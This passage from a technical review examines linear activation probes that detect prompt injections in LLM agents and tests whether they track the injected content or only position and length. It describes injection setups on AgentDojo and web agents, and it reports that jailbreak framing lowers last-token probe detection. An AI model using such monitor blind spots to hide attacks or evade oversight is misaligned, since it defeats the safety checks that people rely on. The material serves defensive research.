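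In seen applications, the matched negatives removed most of the false alarms and barely reduced detection of plain-text attacks. Results on harmless instructions improved even though none of the probes had any in their training data. These differences don't show up in the standard evaluation, where all three kinds of probe score about the same, close to 1.00.

The researchers showed where the improvement comes from with an ablation, adding one ingredient at a time to the standard data. These are the medians for seen applications.

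| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| + clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| + clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| + every clean-run moment | 26% | 91% | 54% |
| + look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| + clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

The comparison between twins and other clean moments is the most informative one for position. Both rows add the same number of clean examples, but adding examples from other positions cuts false alarms on twins by 12 points, while adding twins cuts them by 35. Only about a third of the benefit therefore comes from having more clean data, and the rest comes from having clean examples at the same moments as the attacks.

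A "moment" also includes the document, the tool and the task, though, not just the step number. The twin of a poisoned bill is a clean copy of the same bill, opened by the same tool for the same task, while a clean moment from elsewhere usually differs in all three. A probe trained on the standard data could learn that an agent that has just opened a bill has probably just read an injection, without using the step number at all. Training on twins would correct this mistake too. The ablation therefore shows that probes trained the standard way respond to the circumstances in which attacks arrive, but it doesn't show how much of that response is to conversation position itself. The 0.80–0.86 from the four counts shows only how much position would help a probe that used it.

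For a monitor that sends suspicious outputs to a slower second check, the gain depends on the threshold. At the default threshold, the median number of checks fell from 315,000 to 74,000 per million tool outputs in seen applications. At the stricter training-application threshold, the number of checks hardly changed, but the share of successful attacks caught rose from 79% to 95%. Most of that rise comes from the fitting method, since the same regression trained on standard data caught 91%. The sample of successful attacks is small (48 to 163 per model), and the new data clearly changed the share caught in only one of the six models. The main evidence for using matched negatives is the drop in false alarms. At the same strict threshold, the probe trained with matched negatives flagged 2% of look-alikes, compared with 22% for the standard probe.

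### Other explanations for the improvement

A higher score against twins could come from recognizing the injection or from some other difference between an attack and its twin. Most twins are shorter than their attacks, so the probe could be using length. The look-alikes in the training data reduce this problem because they are long but still negative. They may not remove it, because an activation might also reflect how long a bill from that tool normally is. In Kale and Vishwanath's example, the clean bill also lists a car rental for 98.70 where the poisoned one has the attacker's block, so a probe could respond to the missing rental as well as to the added block.

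The probe may also be recognizing the attacker's account details. AgentDojo uses one attacker account per application, such as the same bank account in every banking attack. A probe trained on banking could learn that account number and use it to detect attacks on new user tasks. Kale and Vishwanath did not test this possibility with fresh accounts. However, new applications share no attacker accounts with the training applications, so the probe could not rely on familiar accounts there. Its median AUROC against twins was 0.92 in new applications, down from 0.98 in seen ones.

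Detection in new applications is weaker in other ways too. Scores are lower there, so at the default threshold the probe trained with matched negatives flags only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Resetting the threshold on the new application's normal traffic doesn't restore the matched-negative probe's lead. It then caught a median of 74% of successful attacks, while the standard probe caught 87% with a similar false-alarm rate. A cutoff that flags only 1% of normal outputs is high enough to exclude most clean twins, which hides much of the standard probe's weakness. In four of the six models, though, the attacks that the matched-negative probe missed succeeded far less often than those it caught.

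The correction for formatting also carries over only partly to other attack prefixes. All the training look-alikes used the same block. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind other prefixes, such as "TODO:", the new probe flagged 49% of them in seen applications. That is well below the 92% for the same regression trained on standard data, but far above the 11% for look-alikes in the familiar block.

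A text-only classifier applied logistic regression to counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output, with no access to the model or the rest of the conversation. Trained with matched negatives, it reached a median AUROC of 0.99 against twins in both settings, matching or beating the probe. In seen applications, it caught a median of 100% of successful attacks at the training-application threshold, compared with 95% for the probe. Word and word-pair counts are therefore enough to separate these attacks from their twins, so a high score on this comparison is weak evidence that a probe reads anything deeper from the activations.

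The text classifier did worse when the wording or the application changed. In new applications, it flagged none of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, it caught 38% of successful attacks in the new ones, compared with 82% for the probe. Activations seem to have an advantage over word counts in these cases, but Kale and Vishwanath did not compare the probe with a modern text detector, which would be a harder test.

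These results all come from one benchmark and one system prompt. In real traffic, injections may not arrive at predictable steps or lengthen what the agent reads. A probe then couldn't use the AgentDojo shortcuts, though it could rely on other regularities instead.

### Does transfer to new attacks rule out the shortcut?

Dong and colleagues, whose training recipe the standard probe follows, tested whether their probes relied on shortcuts, a general concern they took from *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They trained the probes on two AgentDojo environments, two attack wordings and two system prompts, then tested them on combinations in which all three were new. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.934–0.979 across eight models. Dong and colleagues argue that the probes should have failed if they had learned only quirks of the training data.

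This is a good argument against quirks that exist only in the training data, such as a favorite phrase in one attack, but not against regularities that the training and test data share. New wording doesn't change the step at which an agent opens a file, and a different environment still has placeholders that the agent reads at predictable points. Kale and Vishwanath's baseline scored 0.91–0.96 in applications absent from its training data, so the shortcut itself transfers.

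Dong and colleagues also measured a probe's reliance on shortcuts by the gap between its training and test AUROC. The gap narrowed as they added training data, which they interpreted as less reliance. But a shortcut that works in both the training and test data raises both scores, so the gap can be small even when the probe relies on it. The seven conversation statistics contain no information about what the text says, yet they would look fairly trustworthy by this measure, because their AUROC falls only from 0.96–0.98 on seen applications to 0.91–0.96 on new ones.

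Most of their further tests don't change when the attacks appear. A Chinese version of AgentDojo translates the text but keeps the structure of tasks, tools and injections. A probe for Qwen3-8B trained on the English version reached 0.940 on it. To test attacks adapted to the agent, they had another model rewrite the injected tool output until the agent obeyed, but left everything before that output unchanged. The best probes reached 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested. In another test, they added a sentence telling the model not to encode any awareness of the injection. The best probes reached 1.000 and 0.956, but the extra sentence also made the injected output longer. These tests are good evidence that probes tolerate changes in language and wording, but they do little to show whether probes track position.

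A test outside AgentDojo comes closer, with probes for Qwen3-8B reaching 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks. In one, *InjecAgent* (2024), the attacker's instruction fills a placeholder in the response from the tool that the user's request calls for, so its place is again fixed in advance. The other, *AgentDyn* (2026), supplied more than two thirds of the examples. It has the same four components as AgentDojo, but its user tasks require agents to change their plans in response to what they find, which could make the timing of attacks less regular. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random directions, not with a position-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.965 could come from timing and length.

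Two other features of their work count in the probes' favor. First, an AgentDojo attack appears only if the agent reads the poisoned element, and Qwen3-8B never did in about 44% of its attack runs. Those runs supply negatives without any injection, some at the same step numbers as attacks. They don't isolate the injection's effect, however, because the agent read something else at that point. Second, one defense uses the probe to decide when to insert a warning into the agent's reasoning. Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of clean tasks with this defense and 54.3% when the warning appeared at every turn. If the probe had fired almost everywhere, the two rates would have been about equal. A difference like this could still occur if the probe fired on 18–35% of ordinary tool outputs, the range that Kale and Vishwanath measured for their standard probes.

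The most direct evidence comes from scoring probes on clean twins from environments outside their training data. One of Kale and Vishwanath's six pairs uses the same split as Dong and colleagues' main experiment, training on Slack and the office workspace and testing on banking and travel. Across all six pairs, the standard probes scored 0.97–0.99 in the standard evaluation on new applications, about as high as in the original results, but they also flagged a median of 70% of the clean twins.

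## Which controls separate position from content?

Clean twins keep the point in the conversation fixed and vary whether the injected text is present. This exposed many of the standard probes' false alarms. Researchers use several other controls on probes, most of them devised for other problems. Passing a control is evidence only against explanations under which the probe would have failed. A classifier that uses only the step number would pass some of the best-known controls.

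### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's own ability to memorize. One of their tasks was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags. A probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

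selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8% right, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could have learned almost any labeling of the words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes word identity easier to read.

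A control that assigns each distinct token a random tag doesn't carry over directly to a probe that reads the marker opening an agent's reply, because the marker is the same token in every prompt and would always get the same tag. A researcher could instead assign a random label to each step number and measure how well the probe learns those labels. If it learns them easily, it could also learn that step 2 usually contains an attack.

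Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods it compared. It concludes that the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself, because the best strategy is to memorize one tag per word and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. In real language, the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

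Some later work uses the term "control task" more loosely. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as giving random labels to inputs. This resembles a simpler check in which researchers shuffle the labels among the training examples. A probe trained on the shuffled labels should score at chance on new examples. If it scores well above chance, the evaluation is faulty or the test set is so small that noise can produce high scores.

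Shuffling the labels breaks their link to position as well as their link to content. In the invented example with four attacks and four negatives, a classifier that used only the step number reached an AUROC of 0.84. With shuffled labels, its AUROC would drop to about 0.5, as would that of a probe that detects the injection. A drop to chance therefore shows that the activations contain something correlated with the real labels, but doesn't identify what it is.

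### Untrained networks and position-only baselines

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) applied several controls to the same probe, so we can compare how strict the controls are. The probe predicts whether one tool call depends on an earlier one, rather than detecting injections. For example, a shop's customer-service agent might look up a user's ID and then use that ID to fetch an order.

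The agent was Qwen3-32B, working in the retail part of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. Sun and Kazakov counted a call as dependent if its arguments repeated at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, 286 were dependent. For each pair, the probe read the activations just after both calls, averaged over seven layers. They tested each run with a probe trained on the other runs.

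| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations of the trained model | 0.869 |
| The same activations with shuffled labels, highest of 500 attempts | 0.565 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 0.755 |
| Five position counts, no activations | 0.792 |
| Position counts, tool names and overlapping text, no activations | 0.830 |

The probe's score of 0.869 is well above the shuffled-label control but only modestly above a baseline that uses five position counts: the places of the two calls in the run, the distance between them, the number of calls in the run, and the later call's place as a fraction of that number. These counts alone achieve about four fifths of the probe's gain over chance, because retail agents tend to follow a routine of finding the user, fetching the order, then changing or cancelling it.

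The untrained network has the same architecture and reads the same text, but its weights are random. Its activations still reflect the prompt's words and their order, and a probe on them reached an AUROC of 0.755. The embeddings alone gave 0.533, so the signal arises as information moves between tokens in later layers. Sun and Kazakov attribute it to rotary position encoding, though the causal mask could contribute too. When they combined these activations with the position counts, the AUROC was 0.738, lower than for the counts alone, so the untrained network gave the probe nothing useful beyond position.

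This control shows that the trained model scores higher than an untrained network of the same design. But training could have raised the score either by teaching the model to represent dependencies or by giving it a clearer representation of call order.

To separate position from content, Sun and Kazakov used conditional probing, which combines the activations with the position counts and measures the improvement over the counts alone. Adding the activations raised the AUROC by 0.0775 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127). A small neural network given only the five counts reached an AUROC of 0.781, no better than the linear version, so nonlinear combinations of these counts are unlikely to explain the gain. The probe's advantage over the baseline with tool names and overlapping text was only 0.039 (interval 0.012 to 0.063), so about half of the gain over position could come from features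 that can be computed from the text without a model.

How much activations add beyond position depends on the data as much as on the model. With a stricter definition of dependency that matched only ID fields, position alone reached just 0.658 on the same runs, and the gain from activations rose to 0.289. On TaskBench, a benchmark where the model writes its whole plan at once, Sun and Kazakov tested indirect dependencies, which pass through one or more intermediate calls. Call order alone reached 0.891, and the activations added nothing measurable (−0.02, with an interval that includes zero).

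If the order of calls already predicts the label, a probe that uses dependencies will get nearly the same score as one that uses order, so a gain of zero doesn't show that the model fails to represent dependencies. Injection benchmarks in which attacks always arrive at the same step have the same problem, and only different data can solve it.

### Banners that contain no instruction

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, a June 2026 web-agent study, matches harmless examples to malicious ones more closely than most work on injection probes. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, read screenshots and text from 80 recorded browsing tasks in the Mind2Web benchmark, each 3 to 24 steps long. At every step it received the correct earlier actions from the recording, so an attack could not change what happened next. The attack appeared at one step of each run, as a visible banner on the screenshot, hidden text in the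 page's structure, or text in a tool's output. Each type had five wordings and three placements. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each type on 48 runs and tested it on 20. Each probe's input contained 107,520 numbers per step because it combined several layers and several groups of tokens.

The probe for banners reached an AUROC of 0.998 and passed two common controls. A probe trained on shuffled labels fitted the training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the test data, so the high score didn't come from fitting noise. Comparing each attacked step only with the same step of the clean run still gave 0.997, so the score didn't come from the step number either.

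They then replaced each banner's text and kept its step, screenshot, place, font and color the same. One version contained the malicious text with its characters scrambled, another contained a harmless instruction of about the same length, and a third contained no text. They used the same probe throughout.

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
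| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected scrambled banners, which contain no readable instruction, as reliably as the attack, and could not distinguish the two. The colored box alone did not produce high scores. The probe seems to detect mainly banners that contain text, or characters typical of the attacks, since scrambling keeps the attacks' capital letters and punctuation.

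The scores may depend partly on meaning, since the malicious banner outscored its harmless partner in 90% of the pairs. But there were only five harmless instructions, so the difference could come from features of those particular sentences.

All these comparisons use the same 20 test runs, with one attack in each. The 95% interval for the 0.489 result is 0.327 to 0.647, so the probe may have a moderate ability to tell malicious text from scrambled text that this test was too small to detect. The interval also doesn't reflect how much the result might change if the probe were trained on different runs. The researchers added the matched banners after seeing the 0.998 result, and they describe this part of the study as exploratory.

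The researchers originally planned to use ordinary harmless banners, such as a maintenance notice, as the control. The probe scored those at 0.537 against clean steps, close to chance, but they differed from the malicious banners in color, length and tone as well as in meaning. Once the researchers matched color, font and length, harmless text scored 0.993, so the original control would have made the probe look much more specific to attacks than it was.

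### Why a perfect metadata score proves little

On attacks in page text and tool outputs, the web-agent probes did much worse than the four-number metadata baseline described earlier. The baseline reaches an AUROC of 1.000 because it uses the difference in length between each prompt and its clean version, which is always zero for clean prompts.

The baseline would score just as well if the added text were harmless, such as a recipe, because its perfect score comes from how the researchers paired the prompts, not from how the model represents them. Since counting the added tokens is enough to pass, this comparison can't establish that a probe detects malicious meaning. The baseline's score doesn't show that the probe counts tokens, though. The probe reads only one version of the prompt, so it can't calculate the difference in length, and its lower scores suggest that it had no equally good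 cue. For unpaired data, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* recommends a baseline that uses only the step, the run length and the prompt length.

An extended baseline reached 1.000 on the banners for a similar reason. It received codes for the attack's wording and placement, and those codes exist only where there is an attack.

A more informative control compares attacks with harmless text in the same place. The researchers added harmless page text and tool messages of roughly the same length as the attacks. Attacks against these additions gave an AUROC of 0.355 for page structure and 0.362 for tool outputs, so the probes usually scored the harmless text higher, whereas a useful injection detector should score the attacks higher. The probes may not be blind to content, since consistently scoring harmless text higher would also be a response to content. However, the interval for tool outputs includes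 0.5 (chance), and the lengths matched only approximately.

### Subtracting the activation from before the document

An earlier method, TaskTracker, from *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024), records the activation at the last token of the prompt twice, first with only the user's request and then with the request and a retrieved document. It subtracts the first activation from the second and gives the difference to a linear probe. Both prompts end with the same unfinished sentence, which leads into a list of the requests the model is about to carry out. The best linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on six models, from Phi-3 3.8B to Llama-3 70B. The test attacks included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and malicious requests, though the training data had neither.

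If the activation were a simple sum, with u for the user's request, d for the document and p for position, the subtraction would give

before = u + p₁

after = u + d + p₂

difference = d + (p₂ − p₁)

The user's request cancels out, so the probe can't succeed by learning which requests tend to come with attacks. Kale and Vishwanath point out that TaskTracker holds the conversation fixed in this sense. But position doesn't cancel, because the second reading is taken one document length later in the prompt, and adding an injection makes the document longer.

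Abdelnabi and colleagues recognized that length could be a confound. They trained on single paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and added test examples from HotPotQA, whose texts usually have several paragraphs. Length is a weak cue because it varies much more between such documents than an injection would change it, but the injected versions are still longer on average.

The injections also varied in position, with a third at the beginning of the document, a third at a random point in the middle and a third at the end. A second kind of probe, which measures the distance between the two activations after a learned transformation, gave similar distances for all three positions, though somewhat larger ones at the end. The training data also had injections at all three positions, so the result shows that one detector can cover them all, but not whether a detector trained on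 one position would work at another.

A further test made the clean documents harder to distinguish by putting the same extra question in both versions. The clean version worked the question into the prose with a phrase like "you may be wondering" and answered it immediately. In Phi-3 3.8B, linear probes at the middle and later layers still reached 0.989 to 0.997, which rules out a probe that reacts only to the question's topic. But every injected question followed the same request to "also please answer the following", so the probe could have relied on that wording. TaskTracker's setup also has only one request and one document, so it doesn't test conversation position, which only varies over a longer run.

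### Holding out whole datasets

Random splits put examples from the same source in both the training and the test data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary text such as company emails from Enron. Six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. For these eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. A probe could learn that text formatted as an Enron email is harmless without learning anything about attacks.

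A linear classifier identified the correct dataset 89.1% of the time from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and 96.6% of the time from sparse features that another network had extracted from those activations.

With random splits, Fomin's attack probe for that model reached an AUROC of 0.996. After merging two closely related datasets, he trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

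In one mixed dataset, half of it malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other examples from the same source and 69.1% when it hadn't, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. Accuracy could drop because the new dataset lacks a shortcut that worked in training, or because its attacks really are different. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts caused the gap. When he removed 14 features that depended on particular datasets, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Removing the 16 activation directions that best identified datasets lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, so some of those directions seem to help detect attacks too.

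Pooling could also account for part of the drop. The 0.912 comes from a single ranking of all the held-out prompts, although a different probe scored each dataset. If one dataset's scores all run high, as they did at the late place in the earlier additive example, the pooled AUROC falls even if every probe ranks its own dataset perfectly.

Holding out a whole dataset gives only indirect evidence about position. Fomin's probe reads the last token in the user's message, which sits further along in some datasets than in others because their prompts differ in length. Position could therefore help identify a dataset, but holding out that dataset changes many other traits at the same time. A position cue shared by all the datasets would still work on the held-out one, as the conversation statistics did when Kale and Vishwanath moved to new applications.

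### Crossing content with position

A more direct test would put the same injection in different places and keep everything else constant. Suppose a researcher has 100 bills, each with one slot near the top and one near the bottom where a sentence can be inserted. Each bill gives four prompts, because the inserted sentence is either the attacker's instruction or a harmless sentence with the same number of tokens, and it can go in either slot. The user's request, the tool, the step number and the total length are the same in all four. Comparing the four versions of each bill also removes the effect of differences between bills.

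Write IE and IL for the average probe scores of the injected sentence in the early and late slots, and HE and HL for those of the harmless sentence. Three quantities summarize the result:

content effect = average of (IE − HE) and (IL − HL)

position effect = average of (IL − IE) and (HL − HE)

interaction = (IL − HL) − (IE − HE)

The interaction measures how much the gap between injected and harmless text changes from the early slot to the late one. These invented scores show four possible outcomes:

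| What the score depends on | IE | IL | HE | HL | Content | Position | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Position only | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Content plus position | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Content, but only in the early slot | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The third row is the additive case from earlier, in which the ranking holds in both slots but late harmless text often raises false alarms. In the last row, the probe is useless in the late slot. Pooling both slots would hide this, because the pooled AUROC is still 0.875.

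The same design works for position in the conversation. The researcher would have the agent open the bill in its first or third tool call, instead of moving the sentence within the bill. Each position would have an injected and a harmless version.

### Training at one place and testing at another

The crossed prompts can also show whether a probe learned at one place carries over to another. The researcher trains a probe on injected and harmless sentences in the early slot, then tests it on other bills with the sentence in the late slot. In this training data, both classes appear at the same place, so the probe can't use place as a shortcut. The random order of objects in Enouen and Galhotra's lists served a similar purpose, since it kept their probe from inferring an object from its place. Several results are possible:

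- If the AUROC and the false-alarm rate both stay about the same, the model represents the content in much the same way at the readout token in both cases.
- The AUROC may hold up while the old cutoff produces many more false alarms or misses. Position then adds to the score without changing the direction that separates the classes.
- A drop in AUROC to around 0.5 or below suggests that content and position are bound together, provided that a new probe trained on the late slot does well.
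- If the new probe fails too, the content from the late slot isn't linearly decodable at that token, and the experiment can't tell whether it is missing or stored in another form.

The researcher should repeat the test in the other direction, and ideally at a third place between the two, because a probe trained at both ends could still fail in the middle.

The closest published test, in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, held out one combination of wording and placement at a time. For banners, the average AUROC was 0.992, and the lowest of the 15 results was 0.879. For text, the average was 0.768 for page structure, with results from 0.446 to 1.000, and 0.787 for tool outputs, with results from 0.233 to 1.000. Each held-out placement still appeared in the training data with the other four wordings, so the probe was never tested on an unfamiliar placement. With 80 runs spread over 15 combinations,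 each result rests on at most about five attacks on average, which could explain much of the spread.

### Moving the text with padding

Moving a sentence from the top of a bill to the bottom changes both its own token position and its distance from the marker that opens the reply. Harmless padding can help to tell these apart. Suppose the injection starts at token 400 and the marker is at token 1,000. The researcher then adds 200 tokens of padding, or moves 200 tokens that are already there:

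| Change | Injection at token | Reply marker at token | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Add padding before the injection | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Add padding between injection and marker | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Move existing padding from after the injection to before it | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

No shift can change only one of the injection's position, the marker's position and the distance between them, because the distance is the difference between the two positions. But each shift leaves a different one fixed. If the probe's score holds steady when padding goes before the injection but changes under the other two shifts, the score probably depends on distance. If the score holds steady only when the injection stays at token 400, the injection's position matters. If it holds steady only when the marker stays at token 1,000, the marker's position matters. The harmless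 versions need the same padding, or the padding would reveal the label.

Padding can itself change the activations, though, because the model attends to it. Attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the padding is unavailable for the injection. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) tests whether padding affects activations by putting up to 128 special padding tokens in front of a prompt, letting the model attend to them, and comparing the activations with those for the original prompt. An injection experiment would more naturally use ordinary prose, with several different texts of each length. If two paddings of the same length change the score by different amounts, the difference must come from their wording.

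In a model with rotary encoding, a researcher could also skip position numbers without adding any text. Numbering the tokens after a certain point 200 higher increases their encoded distance from all earlier tokens, but doesn't change the number of tokens available to attention. Comparing the results with those from real padding would help separate the effect of the encoding from that of the extra text.

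A brief search of the literature found no published use of padding shifts on injection probes, though one may exist.

### What each control can exclude

The table assumes a probe that passes the control, meaning that its advantage remains once the control is in place.

| Control | Explanation it counts against | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels for words | The probe could memorize any labeling of the words just as well | Any cue that goes with the real labels, including position |
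| Shuffled labels | The evaluation gives high scores to noise | Any cue that goes with the real labels, including position |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input text are enough to produce the score | Training gave the model a clearer representation of position |
| Gain over a position-only baseline | The position counts in the baseline explain the whole score | Text length, tool names and other cues missing from the baseline |
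| Same-position pairs | The probe recognizes when attacks usually arrive | Extra length, or the presence of any added text |
| Harmless or scrambled text matched in length and place | The probe reacts to any added text | Typical attack wording; with scrambled text, also a reaction to any readable instruction |
| Difference between activations before and after the document | The user's request reveals the label | The length, format and wording of the document |
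| Whole datasets held out | The probe relies on cues specific to the datasets it trained on | Cues that the datasets share, including position |
| Injected or harmless text crossed with early or late placement | The probe reads only the place, or detects the injection at only one of the places tested | Other differences in wording between the injected and harmless sentences |
| Training at one place, testing at another | The probe's direction works only at the place where it trained | Wording cues that are the same at both places |
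| Padding shifts | The score depends on token position or distance within the range tested | Wording cues that padding leaves unchanged |

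## At which token is an injected instruction easiest to read?

Most probes for prompt injection read the activations at one of the template tokens between the tool output and the agent's reply. In the banking example, this token is the marker that opens the reply. Information about the attacker's sentence can reach it only through attention.

### Why probes read the end of the prompt

The model predicts the first word of its reply from the activation at the last prompt token. Training strengthens attention heads that improve this prediction, and an instruction in the prompt often affects what comes next. For example, an instruction to make a bank transfer might make either a call to the transfer tool or a refusal more likely. Either change requires the activation at the last token to contain some information about the instruction.

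This information takes several layers to reach the marker. In the first layer, a head at the marker can copy only the embeddings of individual words. Over the next layers, attention within the injected sentence combines its words, so the activations at its final words can represent the whole instruction. A head in a later layer can then copy that representation to the marker, either directly or through tokens in between, such as the one that closes the tool output.

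When the model writes its reply, each new token can also attend directly to the injected sentence, so the information doesn't all have to pass through the marker. A probe at the marker can therefore miss an instruction that the model goes on to use.

The last token of the prompt is also a convenient place to probe. It comes after all the text an attacker could have planted, so the probe can be used without knowing where the injection is. Its activation is available before the agent writes anything, which leaves time to intervene. Within one model, this token is usually the same in every prompt, so the probe doesn't have to work across different words.

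Chat templates differ between models, and Dong and colleagues list the final prompt tokens for each model they tested. Qwen3-8B's prompt ends with a new-turn marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. Gemma-4-31B usually continues directly after a tool output, so its last prompt token is the marker that closes that output.

### Six readout tokens in two models

Dong and colleagues compared six readout positions in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Four are consecutive tokens around the assistant marker, numbered −2 to +1. The fifth is at the end of the agent's reasoning, and the sixth is right after the agent writes its next tool call. At each position, they trained a separate linear probe for every layer and tested it on new environments, attacks and system prompts. The table gives AUROC, both averaged over layers and at the best layer.

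| Model and readout position | Training, average | Training, best | Held-out, average | Held-out, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, marker −2 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.950 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-8B, marker −1 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3-8B, marker 0 | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B, marker +1 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 0.936 | 0.976 |
| Qwen3-8B, after reasoning | 0.886 | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.935 |
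| Qwen3-8B, after tool call | 0.877 | 0.894 | 0.700 | 0.794 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, marker −2 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.777 | 0.933 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, marker −1 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.926 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, marker 0 | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.837 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, marker +1 | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.843 | 0.944 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after reasoning | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.737 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after tool call | 0.947 | 0.956 | 0.638 | 0.712 |

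The choice of token around the marker hardly matters at the best layer. The tokens' best held-out scores differ by at most 0.007 in Qwen3-8B and 0.019 in Qwen3.5-9B. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the same held-out data was used to choose the best layer. Averaged over layers, the scores for the four tokens in Qwen3.5-9B range from 0.718 to 0.843, so the choice of token matters more at other layers.

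Probes do worse after the tool call in both models. In Qwen3-8B, they score lower even on the training data, which suggests that the information is harder to read at that position. In Qwen3.5-9B, they reach 0.956 on the training data but only 0.712 on new tasks, possibly because they rely on details of the tool calls that differ between environments.

A probe trained at one of the four marker tokens doesn't always work at the next. Dong and colleagues tested every combination in Qwen3.5-9B and found that transfer depended on the layer and could be better in one direction than in the other. Even a small change to the chat template might therefore require a new probe.

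All these scores come from the standard evaluation, where a classifier can score well from conversation position and text length alone. Some of the differences between tokens could therefore come from how easily those cues can be read at each token. All six positions come after the injected text, so the comparison doesn't show whether an instruction is easier to read at its own tokens.

### Unsafe requests that a final-token probe misses

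*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) also tested earlier tokens, but for harmful requests in a user's prompt instead of injections in tool outputs. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that reads the last prompt token and activates a refusal mechanism if the score is high. Doda trained them on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, which surround the request with role play or other framing. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that resemble harmful ones.

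| Share of prompts flagged | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The jailbreaks contain the same requests as the plain prompts, so the framing must make the requests harder to detect at the last token. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flag many safe prompts.

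Doda then applied the same probes to every token in the jailbreaks they had missed. In 279 of these 696 prompts, the original request appeared word for word, so Doda could find its tokens. In all 279, at least one token in the request scored above the threshold. The highest score within the request averaged 0.946–0.998 across the three models, compared with 0.121–0.174 at the last token. For plain harmful requests, the last-token average was 0.89 or higher.

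This suggests the probe could detect the request at its own words but not at the end. However, it also gave high scores to words in harmless prompts. When Doda took the maximum score over all tokens, the probe flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. In Llama, the maximum score for XSTest prompts averaged 0.998, the same as for the harmful requests.

One possible reason is that Doda trained the probes only on final tokens. Activations at ordinary words may differ from those at template tokens in a way that raises every score, as position did in the earlier additive example. Doda doesn't report a comparison with equally long stretches of harmless prompts, which would show whether the harmful requests score higher. The high scores at the harmful words are therefore weak evidence that the probe detected harm there.

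A larger probe didn't consistently improve jailbreak detection at the last token. SafeSwitch probes first reduce the activation to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, made almost no difference in Mistral, and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo 3.

### The cost of taking the maximum

The maximum can find a short request anywhere in a prompt, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each token of harmless text has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one token does so is

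1 − 0.99ⁿ

for a prompt of n tokens. That is 63% for 100 tokens and over 99% for 500. Real scores at neighboring tokens are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but a threshold that works for one token is generally too low for the maximum of many.

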